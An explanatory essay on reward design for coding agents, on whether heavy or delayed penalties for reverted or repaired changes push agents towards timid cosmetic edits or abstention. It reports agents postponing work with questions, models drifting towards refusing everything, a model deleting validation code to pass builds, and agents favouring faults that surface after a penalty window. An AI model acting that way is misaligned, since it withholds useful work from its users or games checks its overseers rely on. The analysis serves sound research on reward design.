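# Timid coding agents and delayed penalties for defects

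## How does the fate of a merged change become a reward?

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that does software work with little supervision. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and submits the result. Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests run immediately, but it could also depend on what happens later. The agent could receive a reward when the project accepts a change, and a penalty if somebody then has to undo or repair it. It is an open question whether a heavy, delayed penalty would lead the agent to write better fixes or to avoid difficult code.

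### From task to merge, and after

Suppose a few customers of an online shop complain of double charges, and the team asks an agent to make the payment code more reliable. The agent finds that two processes can both pick up the same order. It edits the locking logic, runs the project's tests, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits with a description. The maintainers can discuss the pull request, send it back, close it, or accept it and merge the edits into the shared code. After a merge, the edits may stay as they are. Someone may instead have to write a follow-up fix, a later change that corrects a fault the edits introduced, or may revert the edits with a commit (a recorded set of edits) that undoes them.

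A developer could attach a reward at several points along this path.

| Event | Sign of the reward | How soon the news comes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass or fail | + or − | At once |
| Maintainers merge or close the pull request | + or − | Hours, sometimes days |
| The change is still in place after a set period | + | At the end of that period |
| A follow-up fix corrects it | − | Days to months |
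| A commit reverts it | − | Days to months |

Pull requests from coding agents are often merged, and quickly. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. Just over half of the merged Claude Code requests needed no revision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a median time of 1.2 hours to merge agents' performance fixes and 24.3 hours to reject them.

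Even without a penalty for defects, an agent that receives the same reward for every merge has some reason to prefer small, uncontroversial edits. Across 33,596 agent pull requests, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that changes to documentation, build files and automatic test scripts merged more easily than more complex work, and that unmerged requests tended to change more lines and files. These are correlations, and the larger tasks may simply have been harder, but the agent would still have a reason to prefer smaller edits.

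### How training uses the number

Training adjusts the policy, which is the model's rule for choosing actions. For the payment code, a policy might give a 60% chance to rewriting the lock, 30% to adding a check in one place and 10% to asking the team a question. The reward is the score for one attempt, for instance +1 if the maintainers merge the change.

Making no change also has a score, usually zero. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, using the autocomplete model of the code editor Cursor. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows nothing below that point. Their production reward is more complicated but follows the same idea.

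Training responds to an attempt's advantage, which is how far it scored above or below a comparison average. If every attempt at the payment task passes the tests, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the passes. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several attempts at one task, uses their mean score as the average, and reinforces the attempts that scored above it. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that this reduces the need for a second model that predicts scores. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) uses a GRPO objective to train a coding agent.

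An invented example shows what a defect penalty does within such a group. Every merge earns 1 and the defect penalty, L, is 5, so a change that merges and later fails nets −4. Four attempts at the payment task turn out as follows.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage (group mean −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Renames some variables, survives | +1 | +1.5 |
| Rewrites the lock, survives | +1 | +1.5 |
| Rewrites the lock, causes a fault, reverted | −4 | −3.5 |
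| Makes no change | 0 | +0.5 |

GRPO normally also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign. The rename and the successful repair are reinforced equally. Making no change is also reinforced, though less strongly, because its reward of zero is above the average of a group that contains one heavily penalized failure.

In a real repository nobody could fill in that table, because the team can merge only one of the four attempts and can't see what would have happened with the other three. To get the comparison, a developer would have to replay the attempts in copies of the project or measure each merged change against an average over other tasks.

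The last term, on-policy data, means training data produced by the same version of the model that training is updating. If today's version edits the payment code and the model's developer updates that version on the result, the data are on-policy. Jackson and colleagues stress that the standard update formula holds only for such data, so they deploy each new version of the autocomplete model and collect fresh examples, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. When a revert comes a month after the merge, the developer has probably already replaced the version that wrote the code.

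### How rare and how late the bad news is

*Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) measured how often human developers reverted commits before coding agents existed. The study searched the histories of two proprietary projects at Sony Mobile and four open-source ones for the standard line that the version-control program Git writes into a revert to identify the commit it undoes. Developers had reverted 3% and 5% of the commits in the Sony projects and about 1% in the open-source ones (0.6% to 2%, depending on the project). The median reverted commit had lasted 35 and 24 days in the Sony projects and 1 to 12 days in the open-source ones. In the Sony project with the 35-day median, a quarter of the reverted commits had lasted 91 days or more.

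Many of those reverts had little to do with bad code. In the Sony projects, the main reasons involved outside parties, such as a customer or a remote team changing a requirement, while in the open-source projects most reasons were internal, such as coding mistakes. An agent that lost reward for every revert would sometimes be penalized for a decision made at another company.

Follow-up fixes are harder to count, because nothing in Git links a repair to the change that made it necessary. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) is the most careful attempt for agents. It examines merged pull requests, most of them from the first half of 2025, by five agents in popular GitHub projects. A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it merged into the same repository within 30 days, carried a bug-fix label, and edited at least one of the same files, excluding shared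 files that change in nearly every request, such as changelogs. Of 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had at least one candidate fix.

Two annotators then read 50 pairs and decided whether the later change repaired the specific defect the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model judge, developed against those 45 pairs, classified the rest. One annotator rechecked a sample of its positive verdicts and confirmed 90% of them. In total, 4.5% of the merges had a verified fix, or about 4.1% after correcting for the judge's false positives. Half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week. The method misses fixes that arrive after 30 days, are made in other files, or are inside pull requests with another label, so the authors treat their rates as lower bounds.

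The drop from 22.9% to 4.5% matters to anyone building a reward from such data. A reward based on the simple filter would have penalized 1,032 merged changes, but the closer reading confirmed a fix for only 203 of them. Roughly four in five penalties would have been given without a confirmed defect.

Human code also needs repair, though somewhat less often. Within the same repositories and period, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimated that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects and found a similar difference. By 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines, with fixes accumulating fastest in the first few weeks. Agents' lines also had a higher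 estimated rate of reverts, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

The same agent can look good or bad depending on which event triggers the penalty. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for commits with revert-style messages on each pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after its merge. He found them for 6.1% of requests by OpenAI Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin and 11.5% of human ones. These figures are high next to Sony's 5%, perhaps because a revert of somebody else's edit to the same file would also count. Codex had the lowest rate of the five agents on this measure, but the highest rate of verified follow-up fixes, 5.5%, in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Both studies draw on the same public collection of agent pull requests, though with different cut-offs for repository popularity.

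The reasons for reverting agents' work are mixed too. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) classified 500 reverting commits from agent pull requests, though some of the commits may have been made before the merge. Unintended side effects and overengineering accounted for 22.33%, and code that did the wrong thing for 22.13%. Penalizing an agent for these reverts would push it about as strongly to attempt less as to be correct.

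### What developers train on today

Nearly all published training of this sort bases its rewards on checks made well before the merge. Masud and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software tasks and found that most rewards come from execution, such as whether the code compiles or passes its tests. For repairing reported issues in a repository, the main signal is passing tests, though some systems instead use something easier to compute, such as similarity to a known good patch. Their classification has no category for what happens to a change after the merge.

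Tests are convenient because their results are available during training, but they are also easy to cheat. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), a model trained to repair failing builds reached a 65% success rate after 3,000 steps by deleting the validation code. A maintainer would probably notice the deletion within days. The argument for a later penalty is that it can catch faults that the tests don't cover.

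A few companies go further and learn from users after a short delay. Augment Code says that it trained a code-completion model on developers' ordinary behaviour at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses to Cursor's coding agent into rewards, generally within an hour of the edit. Cursor also measures whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase, but the post reports this to compare model versions and does not say that it feeds into the reward.

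No developer seems to have published an account of training a coding agent on reverts that arrive weeks after a merge. The closest thing is a proposal in Integrity Studio's *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems* (2026), an unreviewed white paper, to convert a change's survival over 21 days into a reward. Companies disclose little about their reward functions, so the lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that none of them train agents this way.

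### The worry, stated exactly

Under a flat merge reward with a penalty, an agent gets +1 for each merged change, whatever its value, and loses a large L whenever a revert or a defect follows. The agent gets the same +1 for renaming variables in the payment code, with almost no chance of a penalty, as for rewriting the lock, which carries a real chance of one. The team would much rather have the lock rewritten, even at some risk, but the formula doesn't include the value of that repair.

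An agent is timid, as the term is used here, when it passes up a riskier change that has a higher expected value to the project than what it does instead. It can limit itself to cosmetic edits to names, comments or formatting. It can make a small, safe edit that treats only the symptom, such as a check that blocks the second charge in one checkout page while both processes can still pick up the order. It can postpone the work by asking questions, as Cursor's agent did for a time. It can also abstain by making no change and reporting that the code looks fine.

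None of these choices is wrong in itself. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, and code that already works needs no edit. Editing it anyway is action bias, the opposite of timidity. Nobody can call a choice timid without estimating what the riskier change would have been worth, and a list of merged pull requests does not contain that estimate.

How much room an agent has to be timid also depends on the task. If it must make a particular failing test pass, renaming variables earns nothing. Open-ended maintenance gives it far more discretion. Timidity is especially likely to affect refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, because the benefits are spread over later work while a fault it introduces can show up straight away. In the samples of merged requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 24.9% of the agents' requests involved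 refactoring, compared with 14.9% of the human ones.

An agent that picks the rename because it has the higher expected reward is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies with whoever set the reward. Avoiding the lock even when rewriting it has the higher expected reward would be a different failure. No published experiment seems to have trained a coding agent on delayed revert penalties and then recorded which changes it chose, so neither failure has been measured directly.

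## When does a penalty for defects make the cosmetic change pay best?

Suppose for the moment that everybody learns of a defect as soon as the change merges, so that delay plays no part. Under the flat merge reward, let p be the chance that a merged change brings the penalty L. The agent keeps its 1 with probability 1 − p and ends up with 1 − L with probability p, so its expected reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − L) = 1 − pL.

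Making no change earns 0, so a change earns more on average when the defect probability p is below 1/L. This break-even probability is 10% with a penalty of 10 and about 1.7% with a penalty of 60. With a penalty of 1 or less, doing nothing is never the better choice, because even a change that is certain to fail earns at least 0.

### Chow's threshold

Chow worked out this rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories and may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the original form. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the classifier should decide only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. The rule carries over to merges when losses are measured against a successful change. The agent's loss is then L for a defect and 1 for making no change, since it forgoes the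 1 it would have earned. The loss from declining is 1/L of the loss from a mistake, so Chow's c equals 1/L, the break-even defect probability.

The classifier doesn't need an exact confidence estimate. With c = 0.2, a confidence of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Similarly, a coding agent facing a penalty of 10 only has to judge whether a change is more or less than 10% likely to fail.

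Work on language models usually puts the rule in terms of success. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a reward of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If u is the chance of being right, the expected score of answering is

u − λ(1 − u) = (1 + λ)u − λ,

which is positive only when u exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That is Chow's threshold. A merged change that fails nets 1 − L, so λ equals L − 1 and the threshold becomes (L − 1)/L, or 1 − 1/L. A chance of success above 1 − 1/L is the same thing as a chance of failure below 1/L.

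Published reward and scoring schemes differ widely in how much certainty they require. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives credit for a patch that passes its unit tests and none for abstaining, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, for example by telling models to answer only if they are more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common scheme that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

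| Scheme | λ | Equivalent L | Acting pays when the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench scoring | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Cursor's autocomplete illustration | 1/3 | 4/3 | 25% |
| +1, −1 and 0, as in Pan and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 90% confidence target in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| A penalty of 60 | 59 | 60 | 98.3% |

The reward of zero for making no change is also a design choice. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives abstention a fixed reward and shows that the best policy stops when the expected value of continuing falls below that reward. If making no change earns r, merging beats it only when p is below (1 − r)/L. With a defect penalty of 10, a reward of 0.6 for handing the job to a person would lower the break-even point from 10% to 4%, while a penalty of 0.6 for leaving the code unchanged would raise it to 16%.

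This describes an agent that knows the odds and picks the action with the highest average reward. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on such a reward drifts towards refusing everything. That drift is a fault of the learning process and would act in addition to the incentive described here.

### Three changes, with and without their benefits

In the online shop example, now with invented numbers, the agent could rename some variables in the payment code, with a 1% chance of causing a defect. It could instead fix the faulty lock, with a 5% chance, or refactor the whole order-handling module, with a 15% chance. The rename is worth 0.1 to the project, the bug fix 3 and the refactoring 8, and a defect from any of them reduces the project's value by 10 on average. In the last column of the table, which is discussed later, the reward includes the benefits but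 the penalty is 60.

| Change | Chance of a defect | Benefit | Flat merge reward, L = 10 | Net value to the project | Reward with benefits, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bug fix | 5% | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Refactoring | 15% | 8 | −0.5 | 6.5 | −1 |
| No change | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the flat merge reward, the cosmetic edit, a rename, scores highest, and the refactoring scores less than doing nothing. But the refactoring is worth 6.5 to the project after allowing for its defects, while the rename is worth nothing because its benefit of 0.1 is offset by a 1% chance of losing 10. The penalty in this comparison exactly equals the project's loss from a defect. An agent that can make only one of the changes will choose the rename, and the project will miss out on the 6.5 from the refactoring.

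The result would hold even if a revert also wiped out the change's benefit. The refactoring would then be worth 5.3, the bug fix 2.35 and the rename very close to zero.

When every merge earns the same reward, any penalty above zero makes the cosmetic edit earn the most, because the changes differ only in their chances of failing and the cosmetic edit is the safest. With a penalty of 0.1, the three changes would earn 0.999, 0.995 and 0.985. Gaps this small might barely affect training, but any effect would favour the rename.

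The size of the penalty, L, determines which changes beat doing nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) solves Chow's formula for the penalty at which a model of given accuracy does better to abstain, and the same calculation works here. The refactoring is worse than doing nothing once L passes about 6.7, the bug fix once it passes 20, and the rename once it passes 100. Between 20 and 100, the rename, which is cosmetic, is the only one of the three worth making. Above 100, the best policy is to leave the code alone.

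The reward in this first case is faulty because it leaves out the benefits. The same problem arises in pay schemes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In the paper's model, raising incentive pay for one task draws attention away from the others, and if those are hard enough to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage.

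One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases is closer to a coding agent with a defect penalty. A worker who is paid by output and uses the employer's machine may wear it out. A worker who owns the machine bears the wear and may use it too cautiously, so the best contract ties that worker's pay more strongly to output. By analogy, a developer who penalizes an agent for damaging the code should also increase the reward for useful work. The comparison is loose because Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers dislike effort, whereas effort has no downside for a model unless the developer penalizes its use of time or computation. For the model, tasks compete instead because it must choose what to do in each attempt.

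### A penalty above the real cost

Now suppose the reward includes the benefits and the penalty rises to 60, while a defect still reduces the project's value by 10. The expected reward is b − pL, where b is the benefit, so a change has a positive expected reward only when p is below b/L. As the last column of the table shows, the refactoring now scores −1 and the cosmetic edit −0.5. The bug fix scores 0, the same as doing nothing. The project would still gain 6.5 from the refactoring and 2.5 from the bug fix, but the agent has no reason to attempt either.

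When the reward includes the benefits, no size of penalty makes the cosmetic edit the best choice. The refactoring scores highest until L reaches 50, which is five times the actual harm from a defect. The bug fix scores highest from 50 to 60, and above 60 the agent does best by making no change. The cosmetic edit outscores the other two only at penalties where all three score below zero, so the agent would choose it only if it had to submit something. At least in this example, a stream of trivial edits suggests that the reward leaves out the benefits, while a run of refusals could come from an inflated penalty.

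Timid behaviour therefore has two separate causes, and a developer can make either mistake without the other. Asymmetry between reward and penalty is not one of them. The column of net values uses a penalty of 10, ten times the merge reward, and still produces the right order because it also includes the benefits.

The economics of accident law reaches the same conclusion by a more general route. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, considers somebody who chooses both how often to do something risky, such as driving, and how much care to take. If z is the number of trips, x the cost of care on each and p(x) the chance of an accident that does harm h, society wants the largest value of

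b(z) − z(x + p(x)h),

where b(z) is the benefit of the trips. A driver who pays exactly h for every accident faces the same sum, and so takes the right amount of care and makes the right number of trips. If damages exceed the harm, the driver takes too much care and drives too little. The proof relies on drivers keeping the benefit of their own trips. A coding agent under a flat merge reward is more like a driver who earns the same for every trip, whether it is to a hospital or round the block.

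A developer can also accidentally inflate the penalty by penalizing the agent for faults it did not cause. Shavell warns that people who must pay for such harm may take excessive care or give up a worthwhile activity. For coding agents the error could be large, since the simple filter of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues flagged 22.9% of agent merges, but closer reading confirmed only 4.5% of all merges. With a flat merge reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, the average merge would earn about 0.55 if the developer penalized only the confirmed cases and about −1.3 if the developer penalized everything flagged. In the second case, an agent that could not tell which merges the filter would flag would do better to abstain. Penalizing everything flagged would lower the average reward as much as a penalty of about 51 for each confirmed case.

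Untraced faults are a reason to raise the penalty. If the developer traces a defect to the change that caused it with probability q, Shavell's remedy is to charge h/q, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that a significant chance of escaping liability is ordinarily the only deterrence reason to set damages above the harm. In the shop, a penalty of 60 would be right if the team traced only one defect in six, and the three changes would then score 0, 2.5 and 6.5 again. The 4.5% is a lower bound, so some increase may be justified, but nobody can calculate how much without an estimate of the missed faults. If faults in refactorings were harder to trace than faults in small fixes, a single multiplier would also be unfair to some changes.

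### When is the agent right to hold back?

The best argument for a heavy penalty is that some defects do far more harm than a fix does good. An error in the shop's payment code could delete order records, expose customers' card details, or take the whole site down during a sale. The team can revert the commit within minutes, but that does not undo a data leak. Suppose, then, that the harm from a defect in this module really is 60. The last column of the table now gives the value to the project as well as the reward, and the agent is right to leave the refactoring alone, because the project would lose 1 by it on average. The agent behaves the same way under the inflated penalty, so we need an estimate of the real harm to know whether it is being prudent or timid.

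That estimate should include rare disasters even if most defects are trivial. Suppose nine defects in ten do 4 units of harm and the tenth does 64, for an average of 10. If a developer thought 64 was too harsh and capped the penalty at 4, the agent would be penalized for well under half of the average harm and would take risks that the project should refuse. Shavell makes this point about legal caps on damages, which lead people to take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. He also shows that a fixed charge equal to the average harm gives the right incentive, so a team doesn't need to measure the harm from every incident exactly. But the average has to suit the kind of change, because a single figure for the whole project would be too lenient with the payment code and too strict with the help pages.

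*Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold for holding back "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that a system should become more cautious as the stakes rise, and that one whose threshold can't change with them is badly built. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* agrees that the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm, but considers this impractical for general-purpose models because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is less of a problem for a company that trains an agent for its own code, because it knows which parts handle money, but it applies fully to a developer whose agent will work for thousands of customers.

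High stakes can also favour making the repair. If the existing lock will sooner or later cause a failure with a loss of 60, repairing it is worth close to 60, and a 5% chance of an equally harmful defect reduces that by only 3. The same goes for closing a known security hole. The heavy penalty is right when the danger comes from the edit and the existing code is tolerable. When the danger comes from the existing code, a reward that counts only the harm done by edits is off by even more than in the first example.

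These calculations do not assume that the agent dislikes risk. It picks the option with the highest average reward. Under the flat merge reward with L = 10, the bug fix earns a reward of +1 in 95 cases out of 100 and −9 in the other five, an average of 0.5. The agent would choose it over a certain 0.4, and turns it down only because the rename averages 0.9. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, likewise assumes that everyone involved is risk-neutral, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion. If training also made a model averse to risk itself, that would add to the effect described here.

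### Testing as an alternative to avoidance

So far each change has had a fixed chance of failing, but an agent can lower it by testing. For example, it can write a test that starts two processes on the same order, or run the new module on a copy of last month's orders before submitting it. If testing takes effort worth x units of reward and lowers the chance of a defect from p to p′, it raises the change's score when (p − p′)L is greater than x. If the change would score below zero without testing, the score after testing, b − p′L − x, must also be positive, or the agent would still do better to make no change. Under a flat merge reward, b is 1.

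Suppose testing cuts the refactoring's risk from 15% to 6% but takes 0.2 off the agent's reward. With a flat merge reward and a penalty of 10, the expected reward rises from −0.5 to 0.2. If the team has assigned the refactoring and the only alternative is to decline, the agent should test the change and submit it, which is what supporters of a defect penalty hope for. The penalty does less good when the agent chooses its own work, because the rename still has an expected reward of 0.9. Even if testing took nothing off the reward, it would have to bring the refactoring's risk below 1% to make the refactoring the better choice.

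Once the reward includes the benefits, careful testing competes much better with avoidance. At a penalty of 60, the refactoring needs a defect chance below 8/60, or about 13%, so even a modest reduction from 15% would make the agent choose it again, if the reduction took little effort. The inflated penalty then causes a different kind of waste. Suppose the tests that reduce the risk to 6% take effort worth 2. The agent gains 5.4 from the lower risk and runs them, for a total reward of 2.4. The tests reduce the project's expected loss from defects by only 0.9, so it ends up with 5.4 instead of the 6.5 it would have gained from the untested refactoring. This is the excessive care of Shavell's model, but it is still much better for the project than the 0 it gets when the agent refuses.

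Which response an agent learns may depend on how hard each one is. *Removable Defects* argues that recognising a task beyond a system's competence takes far less effort than solving it, and that this effort grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. If that holds for code, a model could learn to spot a risky refactoring well before it learned to test one properly, so it would learn avoidance first. The argument is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that it measures the two kinds of effort in different units. A developer could still reduce the incentive for avoidance by making tests easy for the agent to run and not penalising it for the time they take.

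## Does a delay make the penalty stronger or weaker?

The calculations so far assumed that news of a defect comes with the merge. In practice an agent might earn its merge reward within hours and the penalty weeks later. Many reinforcement learning methods give less weight to later rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step that passes before it arrives. With a daily factor γ, a penalty L that arrives after d days counts as γ^d × L on the day of the merge, and a change has an expected reward of

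1 − pγ^d L.

With a factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 after 30 days counts as 7.4. With 0.95 it counts as 2.1. The refactoring from the shop example scored −0.5 when the penalty was immediate, and now scores about −0.11 at 0.99 and 0.68 at 0.95. The delay weakens the penalty, and at 0.95 the agent would rather refactor than do nothing. It would still prefer the cosmetic edit, which scores 0.98, because discounting shrinks every penalty in the same proportion, so the safest change still scores highest. That order could change if faults in refactorings took longer to appear than faults in cosmetic edits, but at 0.99 the difference would have to be about 270 days.

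A developer does not have to discount. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, assumes a discount factor of 1 for its algorithms. With that factor, a penalty of 10 is still 10 a month later. Under the flat merge reward, delaying the penalty therefore weakens it, or leaves it unchanged if the factor is 1.

Discounting can lower refactoring's score once the reward includes benefits, because the benefits of refactoring often come late too. Suppose the refactoring's benefit of 8 arrives 180 days after the merge, as later work becomes easier. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, that benefit counts as 1.3 and the expected penalty after 30 days counts as 1.1, so the refactoring scores 0.2. The bug fix, with an immediate benefit of 3, scores 2.6. Without discounting, the refactoring would score 6.5 and the bug fix 2.5.

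### Closing dates

A developer also has to decide when to stop waiting for defects. Researchers who train models to predict faulty changes call the wait for a correct label "verification latency". In the usual procedure, which *IRJIT* (2022) describes, a change is labelled defective once somebody finds a fault, or clean if a set waiting time ends first. A change labelled clean may still turn out to be defective. A coding agent receives no penalty for a fault that appears after the waiting time ends. If only a share s of faults appear in time, a penalty of L has the effect of a penalty of sL.

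The effect of a closing date depends heavily on the project, as the reverts studied by Shimagaki and colleagues show. In the Sony project with a median lag of 35 days, a 30-day closing date would miss more than half of the reverts. A penalty of 10 would then act like one of less than 5, and the refactoring would score above 0.25. In the two Android projects, the same closing date would catch more than three quarters of the reverts, although the longest-lived reverted commit lasted 1,190 days. For defects in general, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes an earlier study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*. Defects in that study took between one day and more than 11 years to be discovered, with medians mostly near or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues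 considered a 90-day wait a good compromise between correct labels and data that still resemble current work.

A closing date encourages recklessness, especially about faults that act slowly. Suppose two possible repairs to the shop's lock each have a 10% chance of a fault. The first repair's fault would appear on the first busy evening, while the second's would leak memory until the server crashed two months later. With a 30-day closing date, only the first can lose the agent any reward. The agent can learn to prefer the second without planning to, because training reinforces whatever escapes the penalty.

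In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how late discovery of defects affects training data in 19 open-source Apache projects. They trained 15 kinds of classifier twice, first with the labels available at the time and then with labels that included later discoveries. Classifiers trained on the earlier labels found a significantly smaller share of the code that was actually defective. Leaving out code labelled clean in the latest release raised that share by about 30%. Leaving out too many releases made the results worse, because the remaining data were scarce and old. A developer could likewise leave an agent's recent merges unscored until enough time has passed.

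### When the merge reward has to wait

Withholding the merge reward can reverse the effect of the delay. Suppose the developer gives the +1 only after a change has survived for 90 days, but still applies the penalty as soon as somebody finds a fault, here on day 30. A failed change never receives its +1, so a penalty of 9 gives it the same undiscounted total as before. The expected reward is then

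(1 − p)γ^90 − 9pγ^30.

| Change | No discount | 0.99, merge reward at once | 0.95, merge reward at once | 0.99, merge reward on day 90 | 0.95, merge reward on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Bug fix | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Refactoring | −0.50 | −0.11 | 0.68 | −0.65 | −0.28 |
| Break-even defect probability | 10% | 13.5% | 46.6% | 5.7% | 0.5% |

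At a discount factor of 0.95, all three changes are worth attempting if the reward for success comes promptly, but attempting any of them is worse than doing nothing if the reward comes on day 90. Discounting over 90 days removes almost all of the reward, while the penalty is discounted over only 30 days. The developer can prevent this by discounting both over the same period, or by not discounting.

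Penalties can still arrive before rewards. At the rate and timing that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for verified fixes, a batch of 1,000 merges would produce about 22 penalties in the first week and no rewards until day 90. If the developer updated the model as results came in, and compared each result with a fixed value such as zero, the first updates from that batch would all discourage making changes. Waiting until the whole batch has reached its closing date avoids this imbalance, but the model then learns from older data.

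### Blame after a month of other edits

The longer the delay, the more edits are made between a change and the discovery of a fault in it. A common algorithm for assigning blame, SZZ, finds the earlier commit that last touched the lines changed by a fix, so it may blame a colleague who has since moved or rewritten a faulty line. The version of SZZ used by Falessi and colleagues ignores earlier edits to comments, indentation and documentation. This is sensible because such edits rarely break a program, but a penalty based on this version would never apply to them.

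Penalizing the agent for defects it didn't cause makes doing nothing more attractive, as with the simple filter for follow-up fixes. If false penalties and missed faults balanced out for every kind of change, the noise would slow learning without making the agent more cautious. Learning would slow because, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain, an estimate based on complete outcomes has to average over everything that might happen before the reward arrives.

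The errors are unlikely to balance that neatly, because a later fix can overlap with a twenty-file change in any of the twenty files. Careful checking removes many false matches, but longer jobs may also have more verified fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merges within the same repository, holding the number of files constant, and found that a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. If the shorter job had the average 4.5% chance, the longer one would have about a 22% chance. With a penalty of 10, the expected reward would be 0.55 for the shorter job and −1.2 for the longer one.

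The finding is a correlation and does not prove that large changes cause defects. The paper interprets the number of commits as rounds of work. A vague request or a fragile module could cause both many rounds before the merge and a fault after it, and splitting the same work into smaller pull requests might not remove the fault. The pattern also did not appear in the pooled data from all the repositories, where merges with and without a verified fix had almost the same distribution of commits. A tenfold increase in the amount of code changed after the first version of a pull request, arguably a closer measure of size, was associated with odds only 1.3 times as high.

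A team that wants to reduce defects by limiting the size of changes needs to know what causes them. But an agent that chooses its own work can avoid penalties without knowing the cause, by skipping the kinds of jobs that tend to be followed by fixes. If those jobs are vague requests and work on fragile modules, the agent will leave the hardest maintenance undone.

### A penalty for an older model

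Long waits also conflict with the way some companies train their models. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of its coding model, as often as every five hours. This keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version being trained. At that pace, a revert after 24 to 35 days, the medians in the two Sony projects, would arrive roughly 115 to 168 checkpoints later. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they need large batches to see progress through the noise.

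Waiting 35 days for the results of every batch would keep the data on-policy, but it would allow about ten updates a year instead of about 1,750. The alternative is to correct for the age of the data. Standard methods weight each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that made it. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for training software agents, uses a common form of this correction in which a score has no further effect once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that score pushes it.

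Suppose last month's version rewrote faulty locks in 10% of cases and today's does so in 30%. Under this rule, a late reward for a successful rewrite has no effect, while a late penalty for a failed one counts at three times its normal weight. If today's version rewrote locks in only 3% of cases, the penalty would have no effect and the reward would count at 0.3 of its normal weight. In both cases the late results pull the model back towards its behaviour a month ago, which makes it more timid only if the older version was more timid.

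Delay isn't necessary for avoidance, however. Cursor's agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, even though users' feedback generally arrived within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but more informative, because the user will judge a finished result. They are preparing for gaps of several hours, still much shorter than the month a revert can take.

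### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

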